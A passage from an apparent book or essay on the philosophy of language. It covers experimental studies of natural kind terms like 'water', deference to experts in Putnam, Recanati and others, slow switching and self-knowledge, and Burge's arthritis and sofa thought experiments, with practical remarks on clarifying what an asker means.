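The wording may also have contributed. The full denial was "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars", and a student who focused on the second half might have marked the whole statement true. When the statements were simply "Cats do exist" and "Cats do not exist", only 4 per cent of pairs in the first experiment were contradictory after the discovery about all cats. The experimenters preferred the longer statements because someone can agree that cats exist and mean only that those creatures, whatever they are, exist. But the added clause makes contradictory answers to the longer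 statements hard to interpret. In the stories where the discovery was about the whole kind, the majority also sided with Kripke and Putnam, even in the less favourable experiment.

### Water in a sense

Tobia, Newman and Knobe suspected that people in earlier experiments had wanted to give both answers but were forced to choose one. They recruited 600 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each a story about gold, tigers or water. The water story retold Twin Earth, with astronauts as the visitors. Participants then chose one of three statements: that the liquid is water, that it isn't, or that it is water in one sense but, if you think about what it really means to be water, isn't truly water in another. The table gives the percentages among the 391 people who answered two comprehension questions correctly.

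| Lookalike | In one sense yes, in another no | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68 | 6 | 26 |
| Tiger | 42 | 21 | 37 |
| Water | 54 | 21 | 25 |

Only a quarter gave Putnam's answer about water. Other participants read about a liquid that neither looked nor tasted like water, and 81 per cent of them said simply that it wasn't water. So people don't choose the two-sided statement for every story.

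A compromise is attractive on any questionnaire, however, so the experimenters also split the long statement in two and asked another 182 people to rate each half from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For the lookalikes, the average rating was 4.73 for the statement that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind, and 4.39 for the statement that there is a sense in which it doesn't. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4.

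These stories also bear on whether people accept experts' verdicts about what belongs to a category. Braisby and colleagues had proposed testing this by varying the kind of expert, the familiarity of the category and how surprising the verdict was. For example, people might more readily accept that the birds they call sparrows are really robins than that they are mammals. In the story that Tobia and colleagues used, scientists report that the liquid belongs to a different scientific category from water, but add that the difference matters only for scientific classification. Three quarters of the participants wouldn't say simply that the liquid wasn't water. This doesn't show that they refused to defer, because a participant who accepted both points would have good reason to choose the two-sided statement. An experiment on deference would need experts who said outright that the liquid was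 not water.

In a further experiment, 456 people rated a single statement, such as "The liquid from Twin Earth is water". Some read that somebody wanted to know because a university had to supply its science students with water for a practical test. Others read that the reason was a town's rule requiring approval for home pools of water. A third group read about no particular purpose. People were more willing to count the lookalike as a member of the kind under the town's rule than under the university's, and the third group fell in between.

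The experimenters then replaced the Twin Earth scenario with one about genetically modified salmon from a laboratory, which differed from ordinary salmon only in their genes and growth rate. They asked 150 people online and 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, whether the fish were salmon. Both groups were more inclined to say yes when the fish were for sale at a farmers' market than when they were for laboratory tests.

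### Two senses, two criteria or two purposes

In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue that a word like "water" has two readings. On one, its reference depends on its history, as Kripke and Putnam thought. On the other, it refers to whatever fits a description. The conversation determines which reading applies. Tobia and colleagues favour a similar view and compare "water" with "book", which can mean the object on the shelf or the work an author wrote. These meanings are closely related, and "paper" and "composition" have a similar pair. If words for natural kinds follow such a pattern, speakers don't have to learn the second senses of "water" and "gold" separately.

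A different explanation is that "water" has one sense, and people weigh two criteria, composition and appearance, when they apply it. "Healthy" seems to work like this. Orange juice is high in vitamins but also in sugar, so a person may call it healthy on one occasion and unhealthy on another without the word changing its meaning. Someone who agrees that XYZ is water in a sense and also not water in a sense may then mean only that it is a borderline case, like a man of five foot eleven who is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest asking people about such a man. If people agree with both statements about him too, then their agreement with both statements about XYZ is poor evidence that "water" has two senses.

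The ratings don't settle whether "water" has two senses. If it had two clear senses, people should agree strongly with both halves of the statement, but the average ratings were close to the midpoint. In three experiments that Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä report in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), both appearance and underlying nature affected people's judgements, which varied in proportion to how closely a new sample resembled the familiar ones. We would expect this pattern if people were weighing two criteria. However, when an earlier researcher, Corcoran, asked for agreement with "The liquid is water" and similar statements, most people answered near one end of the scale or the other, and the average fell in the middle only because they disagreed with one another.

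Another possibility is that "water" is true only of H2O and people use it loosely when the chemistry doesn't matter to them. Putnam allowed for such loose use. Tobia and colleagues object that people accept a two-sided statement about a mother who has no feeling for her children and looks after them only to be seen doing it. Nobody thinks she is a mother only in a loose sense. Her case shows that such a statement can express two literal senses, but not that people had two literal senses in mind when they accepted a similar statement about water. The effect of purpose doesn't decide between the explanations either. A town's worry about pools might lead people to use a second sense, give appearance more weight, or see no point in speaking strictly.

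*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) found evidence against the two-senses hypothesis. Haukioja, Toorman, Baggio and Jylkkä gave 600 people similar stories online about lookalike samples, followed by one of three types of question. The answers fitted the view that underlying nature alone decides what belongs to a kind. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 results, in which Haukioja and Jylkkä found that appearance also played a role. People's responses seem to depend heavily on which answers the experimenters allow, and until somebody explains why, the two-senses hypothesis remains a reasonable guess with mixed support.

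### Whether untrained judgements are evidence

The wording of a question had already caused problems in experiments on proper names. In the 2004 study that found Chinese and Western participants divided over Kripke's Gödel story, Machery and colleagues asked whom a speaker was "talking about" when he used the name. Critics, among them Kirk Ludwig and Max Deutsch, pointed out that "talking about" might mean either semantic reference or speaker's reference. Follow-up studies that tried to address such criticisms mostly got the same result. But Toorman and Haukioja, in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, tested the set-up and concluded that people's answers had never reflected what the experimenters intended to measure.

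Michael Devitt raises a more general objection, that these experiments consult the wrong people. He argues that we should prefer the judgements of people who have studied language on questions of reference, just as we trust physicists' judgements about physics. Jonathan Weinberg and others reply that nobody has shown that philosophers have that kind of expertise. Slezak adds that long training can spread an error through a profession as easily as it can remove one. Robert Cummins similarly complained that the philosophers who shared Putnam's judgement about Twin Earth left everyone else out of the discussion. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

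Tobia and colleagues cite their results from graduate students to answer the charge that their participants lacked education. The students took longer over the questions than the online participants and gave much the same answers. But most of them were studying economics, political science, neuroscience or sociology, so they are no substitute for Devitt's specialist in language or a zoologist who classifies fish. The experiment shows that the pattern isn't due to carelessness or lack of schooling, but it doesn't answer Devitt's objection.

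In *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, Cohnitz and Haukioja make a better objection, which doesn't rely on expertise. One of them remembers first encountering Twin Earth as a first-year student and deciding that XYZ was water. He soon changed his mind and clearly felt that he had made a mistake. If he had filled in a questionnaire on the first day, his answer would have counted as evidence against Putnam. They argue that what a person means by a word depends partly on how she would correct herself if she learned more, and that most experiments record only her first reaction.

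Cohnitz and Haukioja contrast "gold" with "bachelor". If researchers found a peculiar brain structure in almost every bachelor and in a few married women, nobody would start calling those women bachelors. But if some greenish metal had the same atomic number as nearly all the gold we know, they think we would come to call it gold. Jylkkä and colleagues had tested corrections of this kind in 2009. They told people whether a new sample shared the underlying nature of a familiar kind, asked them to classify it, and then told them the information had been wrong. Most were willing to revise their classification.

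This supports Putnam, but the underlying nature was the only thing that changed between the two questions, which may have led people to think it should matter. The student's change of mind raises a similar doubt, because he may have revised his answer after an older student commented on it. It is hard to tell whether someone is discovering what he meant all along or picking up the local way of talking.

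Devitt has since moved away from judgements about reference. In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), he and Brian Porter propose to test theories of reference against the way people use words. Chomsky likewise objects that nobody has intuitions about "reference" or "extension", because these are technical terms. That would be a serious problem for experimenters who ask people what a word refers to, but less of one for those who ask whether the liquid in a lake is water. Even if the answers can't settle the theory of reference, they show how people are likely to understand a reply that uses the word, which an answerer needs to know.

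### A chemist and a thirsty walker

Suppose a chemist is about to drop a piece of sodium, which reacts violently with water, into an unlabelled bottle of liquid. She asks, "Is there water in this?" If the bottle holds alcohol with 4 per cent water in it, she needs to hear "yes", preferably with the percentage. A thirsty walker who asks the same question about the same bottle wants to know whether he can drink from it. A plain "yes" would be equally true for him, since "water" refers to the same 4 per cent, but he would take it to mean that he can drink the liquid.

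People may disagree about whether the liquid in a bottle from Twin Earth counts as "water". The answerer should tell the chemist that there is no water in the bottle. If the experiments with two-sided statements are a fair guide, many walkers would accept that there is water in it in one sense and not in another, and some would simply call it water. Whether the asker is a chemist or a walker is weak evidence of what she means by "water". The experiments on purpose seem to support choosing a sense by who is asking, but purpose accounted for only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. Who is asking is better evidence of what she intends to do with the liquid. The answerer can therefore tell the chemist what is in the bottle and tell the walker whether it is safe to drink, without first deciding how many senses the word has.

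## Elm, beech and chicory: deferring to experts, and to which experts

The chemist and the walker can both recognise water in ordinary circumstances, but people also use many words for things they can't recognise. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam (1975) says he can't tell an elm from a beech. He knows little more than that each is a common deciduous tree, so his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet his word "elm" still refers to elms and "beech" to beeches, as they do for other English speakers, so he would be wrong if he pointed to a beech and called it an elm.

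Putnam imagines another Twin Earth, where people call beeches "elms" and elms "beeches". His double there could match him molecule for molecule and still refer to beeches by "elm". So the difference in what the two words refer to can't come from anything in Putnam's head, including a difference between his concepts that he hadn't noticed. He thinks it comes from other people, some of whom can tell the trees apart.

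### The division of linguistic labour

Putnam compares a community to a factory in which people have different jobs to do with gold. Some wear gold rings, some sell them, and some can tell whether a piece of metal is really gold. Everybody to whom gold matters needs the word, but it would be a waste of effort for everybody to learn the test, since anyone in doubt can consult a person who knows it. He calls this the *division of linguistic labour*. His hypothesis is that every linguistic community has at least some terms of which two things are true:

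- Only some of the speakers who acquire the term know the criteria for applying it.
- The other speakers' use of the term depends on "structured cooperation" with those who do.

The hypothesis covers only some terms. Nearly everyone can recognise a chair, so "chair" isn't one of them, and "water" wasn't one before the rise of chemistry. Putnam expected the number of such terms to grow as science advanced and work became more specialised. He left sociolinguists to find out whether small societies with little specialisation have any. These claims are modest and testable, but he also draws a much more controversial philosophical conclusion, that an average speaker who picks up such a term acquires nothing that fixes its extension. In his view, only the state of the whole community fixes it. He compared many words to a steamship, which needs a crew, whereas philosophers had thought of words as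 tools like a hammer, which one person can use.

This point differs from the one about water on Twin Earth, because in 1750 there were no experts who could have helped connect Oscar's word to one liquid and not the other. In the story of the molybdenum pots, the people who cook with the pots depend on experts, the metallurgists. Putnam points out that he had acquired the word "molybdenum" without even knowing whether anyone can make pots out of it.

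*Deferential Concepts* (Recanati, 2000) reports that Keith Donnellan explained the contrast between "water" and "elm" by separating two abilities: picking out ordinary samples in one's own surroundings, and saying what would count as the same stuff anywhere, including on Twin Earth. Most people can pick out water and need a chemist only for strange cases, but Putnam had to rely on other people to connect "elm" with any tree at all.

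How much a speaker has to know varies from word to word. According to Putnam, English speakers expect one another to be able to tell tigers from leopards, but not elms from beeches, so his own inability to tell the two trees apart was no defect in his English. An answerer therefore can't infer from someone's fluent use of a word that they would recognise the thing it refers to.

### What a speaker does in deferring

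Philosophers say that Putnam *defers* to others in his use of "elm". The word can mislead, because people also defer to experts about facts. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, call believing what experts say about a subject *epistemic deference*. *Semantic deference* is wanting one's word to refer to whatever the experts use it for. A gardener who asks a botanist when elms flower may already know which trees elms are and defer only about the facts, whereas Putnam had to rely on others even to ask a question about elms.

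Philosophers hold several views of what semantic deference consists of. Kripke required an intention to keep the reference a name already has, but few people think about reference when they pick up a word. A weaker condition is that the speaker would accept correction. Somebody who has never considered how others use "elm" may still say "Oh, I thought that was an elm" when a forester tells him the tree is a beech. Michael Devitt's condition is weaker still. On his view, a person's use of a name refers to its bearer if his ability to use the name has the right causal history, which his place in the community's chain of use provides. He needs no present attitude towards the people he got the name from.

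### Recanati's deferential operator

Recanati tries to describe what happens in the mind of someone who uses a word he barely understands. A student has heard that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches, but he knows only that a synecdoche is a figure of speech. (It uses a part for the whole, or the whole for a part, as when a farmer hires "hands".) If the student's own understanding settled what he meant, his remark that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches would be true even if Cicero used plenty of metaphors and no synecdoches, but intuitively the remark would then be false.

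Recanati's explanation uses David Kaplan's distinction between the *character* of an expression and its *content*. The character is a rule that takes us from the circumstances of use to what the expression contributes to the claim. The character of "I" is roughly "whoever is speaking", and when Oscar says "I", the content is Oscar. Recanati proposes that the mind has a *deferential operator*, written R<sub>x</sub>( ), which works like quotation marks:

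1. The student has the word "synecdoche" but no concept of his own that fits it.
2. His mind applies the operator to the word, with his teacher in the place of *x*, and forms the concept R<sub>teacher</sub>(synecdoche).
3. The character of this concept is a rule: its content is whatever "synecdoche" expresses when the teacher uses it.
4. The teacher uses the word for synecdoches, so the student's thought is about synecdoches too.

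Donnellan suggested that people in this position have only a belief about a word. The student would believe that Cicero's prose is full of things called "synecdoches". Recanati keeps the mention of the word but puts it in the rule for working out what the student means, not in what the student believes. Similarly, when Oscar says "I am tired", we need a rule about the word "I" to work out whom he means, but his claim is about himself, not the word.

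On this account, deference has to end somewhere. If everybody used "elm" only to mean what others meant by it, the word would refer to no tree. Andrew Woodfield, to whom Recanati is replying, rejects this and describes people who defer to others who defer in turn, with no clear stopping point. Recanati answers that those cases involve a different sort of deference, which doesn't determine the content of a thought. He doesn't consider the possibility that expertise is divided among several people. If one forester knows elm bark, another the leaves and a third the seeds, and none of them will call a tree an elm until the other two agree, then none of them uses "elm" on her own authority. Yet together they examine the trees, and the word refers to elms. So some contact with elms is necessary, but it doesn't follow that any one person must have mastered the word.

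Woodfield's other, stronger objection is that most people with a partial grasp of a word aren't aware of quoting anybody. He accepts that the operator fits a tourist who reads "kachna" (duck) on a Czech menu and announces that he will have kachna, because the tourist knows that he doesn't understand the word and uses it as if in quotation marks. But learning a word is usually gradual, while quotation marks are either there or not, so it is hard to say when somebody who is slowly getting to know elms would drop them.

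Recanati concedes both points and changes his account. He first considers whether the mind supplies a deferential interpretation by default whenever a word lacks any other, but rejects this because he holds that a thought can't contain a part that doesn't yet mean anything. He finally proposes that a public word becomes a concept as soon as somebody acquires it, and that deference is built into that concept. As the learner comes to recognise elms, this concept gradually merges with one based on what he sees, though Recanati admits he doesn't know how. The change answers Woodfield, but it gives up most of what made the operator informative, because deferring is no longer something the speaker's mind does to a word.

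De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, object to choosing the teacher as *x*. They argue that the student trusts her for information, but that the best experts in rhetoric fix what his word means, and that she defers to them too, although she knows their definition. Suppose she has confused synecdoche with metaphor. If she were *x*, the student's remark would be about metaphors, and he would hardly accept that when he found out. The same goes for dictionaries and parents. We rely on them because we think they follow the right source.

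De Brabanter and Leclercq then distinguish speakers by the source they treat as final. For some words, that source is a definition experts have agreed on, which corresponds to an expert-based reading. For others, it is the nature of the thing. A speaker who consults today's experts about these words is really relying on future experts who will know more, so this corresponds to a world-based reading. For a word like "game", which nobody has managed to define, people defer to how their whole community ordinarily uses it. Sometimes a speaker doesn't defer and goes by his own understanding. The same person may rely on different sources for different words, and two people may disagree about a word without realising that they are relying on different sources.

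### Where the experts get their authority

In *Meta-Externalism vs Meta-Internalism in the Study of Reference*, Cohnitz and Haukioja accept that botanists Putnam had never met help determine what he meant by "elm", but argue that they do so only because of facts about Putnam. What the word refers to depends on things outside him: the trees and the people who can identify them. *How* it refers (whether experts, underlying natures, causal chains or his own descriptions determine what it refers to) depends on how he is disposed to apply and interpret the word, including his readiness to correct himself. They call this view *meta-internalism*. A *meta-externalist* denies that a speaker's psychological states settle how his words refer.

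Their main argument is a thought experiment about a community in which everyone uses names just as the description theory predicts. They take "Gödel" to stand for whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and they understand one another on that basis. Suppose that, whatever these people do, some outside fact makes Kripke's causal account true of their names. If Schmidt did the proof, they will successfully exchange information about Schmidt in sentences that are about Gödel and often false. Reference of that kind would not help explain how they communicate, and explaining communication is the reason for having a theory of reference.

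The argument works against anyone who thinks that reference could be independent of everything speakers do. It is less effective against a meta-externalist who appeals to the community's practice, because in this community the practice itself follows descriptions. Cohnitz and Haukioja anticipate the reply that a few experts might use names in Kripke's way and settle what the names refer to for everyone else. In response, they suppose that all the experts died five minutes ago. But anyone who believes that a word's history matters will doubt that a language changes that quickly.

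Louis deRosset raises a harder case, a three-year-old boy named Ethan who learns at kindergarten that Peter was an important man who told many people about Jesus. Ethan seems to refer to the apostle, but he can't yet reliably distinguish a word from what it stands for, let alone form a view about what his teachers meant. Cohnitz and Haukioja reply that deferring requires only a disposition, not thoughts about words. If Ethan lacks even the disposition, they say, his "Peter" may happen to refer to the same man, but not in the way an adult's does. They leave open whether a child needs some understanding of other minds to have such dispositions, so part of their case depends on developmental psychology. Cohnitz and Haukioja (2025) have since defended meta-internalism at book length in *Foundations for metasemantics*.

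Cappelen and Deutsch take the opposite view, that reference requires no deference of any kind. They point out that the word "deference" doesn't occur in Putnam's paper, nor in the one in which Burge introduced his arthritis patient. On their reading, Putnam said only that people rely on others to find out whether something is gold, which is epistemic deference. They then use Kripke's arguments from ignorance and error against deference. A man who thinks gurus are the experts on arthritis, or who refuses to listen to experts because he regards them as agents of oppression, still uses "arthritis" to refer to arthritis. People also talk about tallness, though there are no experts on it. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, everyone else could still have talked about quotation.

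Cappelen and Deutsch give the example of Alfred, an anarchist whose neighbours have a noisy baby called Alpha. Alfred has read Kripke and trained himself never to intend to use a name as others do. Yet when he says he wishes Alpha wouldn't scream so much, he seems to be talking about the baby. A critic might reply that Alfred defers in his behaviour, whatever he says about himself. Cappelen and Deutsch invite the critic to specify that behaviour and then stipulate that Alfred refuses to do it.

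That stipulation matters more than it seems to. Suppose the neighbours tell Alfred that he misheard, and that Alpha is their dog and the baby is called Beatrice. If he says "Then I wish Beatrice wouldn't scream so much", he has accepted correction, which is the disposition that Cohnitz and Haukioja require. If he keeps calling the baby "Alpha" whatever anyone tells him, it is natural to say that he has a private name for her. Alfred is a good counterexample to the claim that speakers must intend to defer, but a poor one to the claim that they must be open to correction.

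Cappelen and Deutsch also raise a problem about who the experts are. Their example is arthritis, but the problem applies to elms too. A botanist who speaks only Mandarin may know everything about elms but has never used the English word. A linguist may know the history of the word "elm" and be unable to recognise the tree. A botanist who learned English late may know the trees and wrongly believe that "elm" covers hornbeams too. Defining the relevant experts as people who know about elms *and* use "elm" correctly doesn't solve the problem, because there must then already be a correct use for them to follow, so they can't be the ones who determine it.

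This suggests dividing the work of answering a question between someone who knows what the words refer to and someone who knows the subject. The botanist from China can tell a British gardener how to treat a sick elm once an interpreter tells her which tree he means. Her knowledge of elms doesn't depend on any language, but what "elm" refers to depends on how English speakers use the word. Problems arise when English speakers don't all use a word the same way.

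### Chicory and slow switching

De Brabanter and Leclercq imagine a Briton, Tom, who lives in the United States. His American partner tells him to put his pants on because her mother is about to arrive, and he protests that he is already wearing pants. Both defer to ordinary usage, but he defers to British usage and she to American. Tom is at least aware of the difference, and a speaker who isn't is in a stranger position.

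In Britain, "chicory" usually means a pale, tightly packed head of leaves that American shops sell as "endive". Many Americans use "chicory" for a loose, frilly salad plant that the British call "endive". *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, by Jackman, quotes a passage in which Keith Butler describes an American who comes to Britain for a long stay. She knows little about chicory and assumes that the word means the same in both countries. As Butler understands Putnam and Burge, she now defers to the British, so her word comes to refer to a different plant without her knowing.

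Philosophers call this *slow switching*. In the original version, somebody unknowingly moves from Earth to Twin Earth and stays for years, until his thoughts about "water" are about XYZ. The example matters because people normally know what they are thinking without investigating. Sorgiovanni (2015), in *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, contrasts this with knowledge of other people's thoughts, which requires evidence from what they say and do. But if the content of a thought depends on the thinker's surroundings, it seems she would have to study them to find out what she was thinking.

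Burge answered this worry in 1988 with the example "I hereby judge that water is a liquid." Nobody can make that judgement without also thinking that water is a liquid, and whatever gives the thought its content gives the judgement about it the same content. On Earth both concern H2O, and after a long stay on Twin Earth both concern XYZ, so the two must match. A person can know what she is thinking without knowing that the conditions required for the thought hold, just as she can know what she sees without first investigating what makes seeing possible.

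In 1989 Paul Boghossian objected that this protects too little. Somebody learns that he has moved between the planets several times, but not when. Boghossian then argues as follows:

1. If a person knows something at one time and later remembers everything he knew then, he still knows it.
2. The traveller can't say now whether a thought he had last year was about water or about the liquid on Twin Earth.
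3. He hasn't forgotten anything.
4. So he didn't know last year what he was thinking.

The weak point is the principle about memory. People can lose knowledge without forgetting anything, because new information can give them a reason for doubt. Someone who saw her neighbour in the street yesterday knows whom she saw. If she then hears that the neighbour's identical twin is in town, she may no longer know, though her memory is as good as before. News of the switches could affect the traveller in the same way.

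Other externalists reply that knowing something requires ruling out only the *relevant alternatives*, the ways of being wrong that might actually arise. I can recognise my parents even though I couldn't tell them from their doubles on Twin Earth. Since nobody travels to Twin Earth, nobody needs to rule out having the thoughts they would have there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the complaint that externalists can't base their theory on one piece of science fiction and then dismiss another as irrelevant. But an invented case can show what content depends on even if the possibility it describes is too remote to threaten anyone's knowledge.

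In 1995, Peter Ludlow raised an objection based on everyday life rather than science fiction. He argued that if externalists are right, the contents of our thoughts may change whenever we move between groups that use the same word differently, which people do all the time. He compared this to counterfeit money. Where fake coins are common, a person can't tell at a glance that his coin is real, even when it is. Likewise, if these changes are common enough, they might undermine our knowledge even of thoughts whose contents have never changed.

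Jackman doubts that such cases are so common. The American accepts an Englishman's corrections about chicory only because she doesn't know that the two countries differ, so her readiness to defer to him shouldn't be enough to change what she means, though a long period of discussing chicory only in England might change it. Butler also imagines a brand of cola with slightly different recipes in Europe and the United States, and suggests that a traveller who drinks both would unwittingly have two concepts. Jackman answers that such a name refers to whatever that company makes, so a change of recipe doesn't produce a new kind.

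Jackman then argues that self-knowledge is a bigger problem for internalists. The customer who thought all gold was yellow, and who accepts the jeweller's correction, will say he used to have a false belief about gold. An internalist who thinks the customer's own understanding determines his concept has to say that his old belief was true but involved a different concept, and that he is now mistaken about his own past thoughts. The same would happen whenever anybody accepted a correction about a word, which is far more often than people move between countries. The argument works against internalists who hold that being corrected changes a person's concept, but not against those who think the customer was following a rule such as "the same metal as this, whatever it looks like" all along.

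So externalists can keep a good deal of self-knowledge. The American knows she is wondering about chicory, and Burge explains why she can't be wrong about that. But she can't say which plant chicory is, or whether she meant the same plant ten years ago, and this can spoil her reasoning. Suppose she remembers from home that chicory has frilly leaves, hears from her neighbour in Leeds that he grows chicory, and concludes that he grows something with frilly leaves. Both premises may have been true when she acquired them, but if the word changed its reference in between, her argument is invalid and she can't notice this by thinking about it. Sorgiovanni argues that this is particularly awkward for Burge, who takes a person's reasons to be rational relations between her mental states, because slow switching can prevent her from knowing what those relations are.

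### Questions that an asker can answer

The American in Leeds has a recipe that calls for chicory, and she asks a greengrocer how long to cook it. He has heard that Americans use the word differently, so he asks, "Do you mean chicory or endive?" She says "chicory", because that is the word in her recipe. Her answer doesn't tell him which plant she means, but he may think it does, because the same answer from a British customer would have settled the matter. The botanical names *Cichorium intybus* and *Cichorium endivia* would be more precise but even less useful to her.

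A clarifying question helps only if the asker knows something that distinguishes the candidates. Asking her to choose between two names doesn't help if she associates the same things with both, as Putnam did with "elm" and "beech", because she can only repeat the word she started with. The greengrocer would do better to ask where the recipe comes from, whether the dish is a salad or a hot vegetable, or whether the picture shows a pale, tight head or loose, frilly leaves.

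Which of these questions will work depends on what the asker knows. Asking about appearance doesn't help if she has only read the word, or if both metals look the same to her, as they do to the cook with the aluminium pots. The cook can still say on which planet she bought them. Place is often the best thing to ask about, since people tend to remember where they met a word even when they know little else about it. If the asker has lived in two countries, the question should be about this occasion, such as where the recipe came from rather than where she grew up.

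Suppose a man who knows no more about trees than Putnam did asks whether the elm in his garden could catch Dutch elm disease. Everybody he might defer to uses "elm" for the same trees, so the uncertainty is about whether his tree is one of them, not about what the word refers to. He can't answer "Are you sure it isn't a beech?", but he can go outside and see whether the bark is smooth and grey, as on a beech, or rough and deeply furrowed, as on a mature elm. If it is smooth, the useful reply is that the tree is probably a beech, which doesn't get the disease.

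Sometimes the asker can't answer any such question, perhaps because she is writing a shopping list and has only the word. The greengrocer can then answer for both vegetables and let her check later which one she has. He can tell her to braise the heads for about half an hour if they are pale and tightly packed, or to serve the leaves raw if they are loose and frilly.

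## Arthritis in the thigh: when the asker misunderstands the word

The man with the sick tree knew too little about elms to say what makes a tree an elm. Other people have a definite but mistaken idea of what a word applies to, and may use the word for years before they say something that reveals the mistake. Burge based the best-known argument for social externalism on a patient's remark to his doctor that reveals such a mistake.

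### One patient in two communities

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a man who has had arthritis for years. He correctly believes that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He is intelligent and speaks English well. He also comes to believe that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor. The doctor replies that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, a definition he could have found in any dictionary. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

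The second step is to imagine the same man living the same life in a different community. From birth until he tells the doctor about his fear, his physical history is the same, and he has the same ailments, pains and inner monologue. He picked up the word "arthritis" from the same casual conversations or reading, and nobody ever told him whether it could apply to a thigh. But in this community, doctors and well-informed laypeople also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh, and dictionaries define it that way. Philosophers often call this wider class "tharthritis". When this man says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is using the word correctly, and what he says is true.

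In the third step, Burge argues that the second man has no beliefs about arthritis. Nobody around him has a word for inflammation of the joints alone that he could have learned, and it is hard to see how else he could have acquired the notion. So in our English we can correctly say that the first man believes he has arthritis in his thigh, but not that the second man does. The same goes for their other beliefs, such as that stiff joints are a symptom of arthritis. The two men are alike in body and experience, so Burge attributes the difference between their beliefs to the people around them.

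The two men's beliefs already differ before the doctor corrects the patient. Burge points out that they would have differed even if the patient had died as soon as he voiced his fear. The correction matters because the patient's response to it is evidence of what he believed beforehand.

Sawyer (2003) notes in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism* that Burge doesn't present the argument as a deductive proof. The third step is an interpretation of the second man, and someone who thinks that both men have the same beliefs can interpret him differently without contradiction. Burge objects that such a person would have to reinterpret a great deal of what people ordinarily say.

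### What the argument adds to Putnam's

Putnam argued that his twins' words referred to different liquids. Burge argues that the two patients differ in what they fear and believe, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* counts this extension from words to states of mind as one way he went beyond Putnam. Burge's example also differs in its setup, because his two communities can have exactly the same diseases and classify them differently, whereas on Twin Earth the liquid itself is different.

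The argument also works for words that don't stand for natural kinds. Segal (2000), who rejects Burge's conclusion in *A Slim Book about Narrow Content*, explains why "arthritis" is one of them. The word comes from the Greek for "joint" and an ending that indicates inflammation. More than 200 conditions can cause arthritis, including ordinary wear and tear, gout, lupus and tuberculosis. They have no common underlying nature, so a speaker can't fix the word's extension by pointing to a swollen knuckle and meaning "the same disease as this, whatever it is".

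Burge also uses "sofa", "brisket" and "contract" as examples. Suppose a man thinks that a contract has to be in writing, and asks a lawyer whether he has a contract with the builder who shook hands with him on a price. He has no contract as he understands the word, but he may well have one in English law, so he would be unwise to act on an answer that used the word his way.

McKinsey (1993), in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, argues that the conclusion is narrower than many philosophers took it to be. He imagines Arthur, a researcher who is the first to single out inflammation of the joints as a condition and hasn't yet named it. Arthur believes the condition is painful, and this belief can't depend on his community's word for it, because there isn't one. So the patient's case shows at most that a person's beliefs depend on other people's usage when he doesn't fully understand the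 concept.

Burge tried to extend the conclusion by reversing the story. A man who thinks, as we do, that "arthritis" applies only to joints lives in a community that uses the word more widely. When his doctor tells him that he has "arthritis" in his thigh, he accepts the correction. Burge says that the concept they are both using is not that of arthritis. McKinsey replies with a case in which rheumatologists vote one evening to widen the word, and everyone hears the news except a man who is asleep. It would be absurd to say that he wakes up without his old concept. This reply is convincing for an overnight change, but less so for someone who learned the word in the community with the wider usage and has always been ready to use it as the doctors there do.

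The narrower conclusion is enough for an answerer, because this kind of problem rarely arises with people who fully understand their words. Burge thought that people commonly, or even normally, understand many words only partially. His argument doesn't depend on that, since it requires only one possible patient, and we can't use it to estimate how many real patients are like him.

### A man who doubts that sofas are for sitting on

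The patient could have avoided his mistake by looking in a dictionary. In *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind* (1986), Burge instead describes a man who knows the dictionary definition of a word and doubts it. As Sawyer sets out the case, the man, whom Burge calls A, learned the word "sofa" in the usual way and can pick out sofas as well as anybody. He knows that people say they are furniture for sitting on, but he begins to suspect that this is a delusion or a cover story, and that sofas are really works of art or religious objects. He is willing to test his theory and proposes reasonable ways to do so.

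His counterpart, B, has the same physical history, but the things around him that look like sofas are works of art or religious objects, which Burge calls "safos". Most of them would collapse if anyone sat on them, as everyone there commonly knows. B at first assumes that other people regard safos as furniture, then comes to doubt that they are. He is right about safos but wrong about what other people think, the reverse of A's position on sofas. Burge concludes that A's thoughts are about sofas and B's are about safos, although the two men are physically alike.

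Sawyer stresses that A hasn't misunderstood the word, since A applies it to the right things and only has a false theory about them. Somebody who calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas" has only a partial grasp of the concept, because they apply the word to the wrong things. On Burge's account, competent speakers arrive at a definition by reflecting on typical examples, and they may describe those examples wrongly. A can therefore doubt the definition of a sofa and still know which things are sofas. Burge thinks he could construct a similar case for any word that applies to physical objects, events, stuffs or properties, since people can have odd theories about all of them.

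The sofa case is in one respect weaker evidence for social externalism than the arthritis case, because the two men have different objects in their living rooms as well as different communities, and the difference in their thoughts might come from the objects alone. But the case shows that deviant use doesn't always come from ignorance of the language. If A asks a shop assistant whether a certain sofa will bear his weight, she can take the question at face value and invite him to sit down. Reading him a definition of "sofa" would be pointless, because he already knows it and thinks it is false.

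### Whether the patient has his own concept

The obvious objection to Burge is that the patient's words need reinterpretation. On this view, he meant some wider class of ailments by "arthritis", so he had the same belief as the man in the second community, and that belief may have been true.

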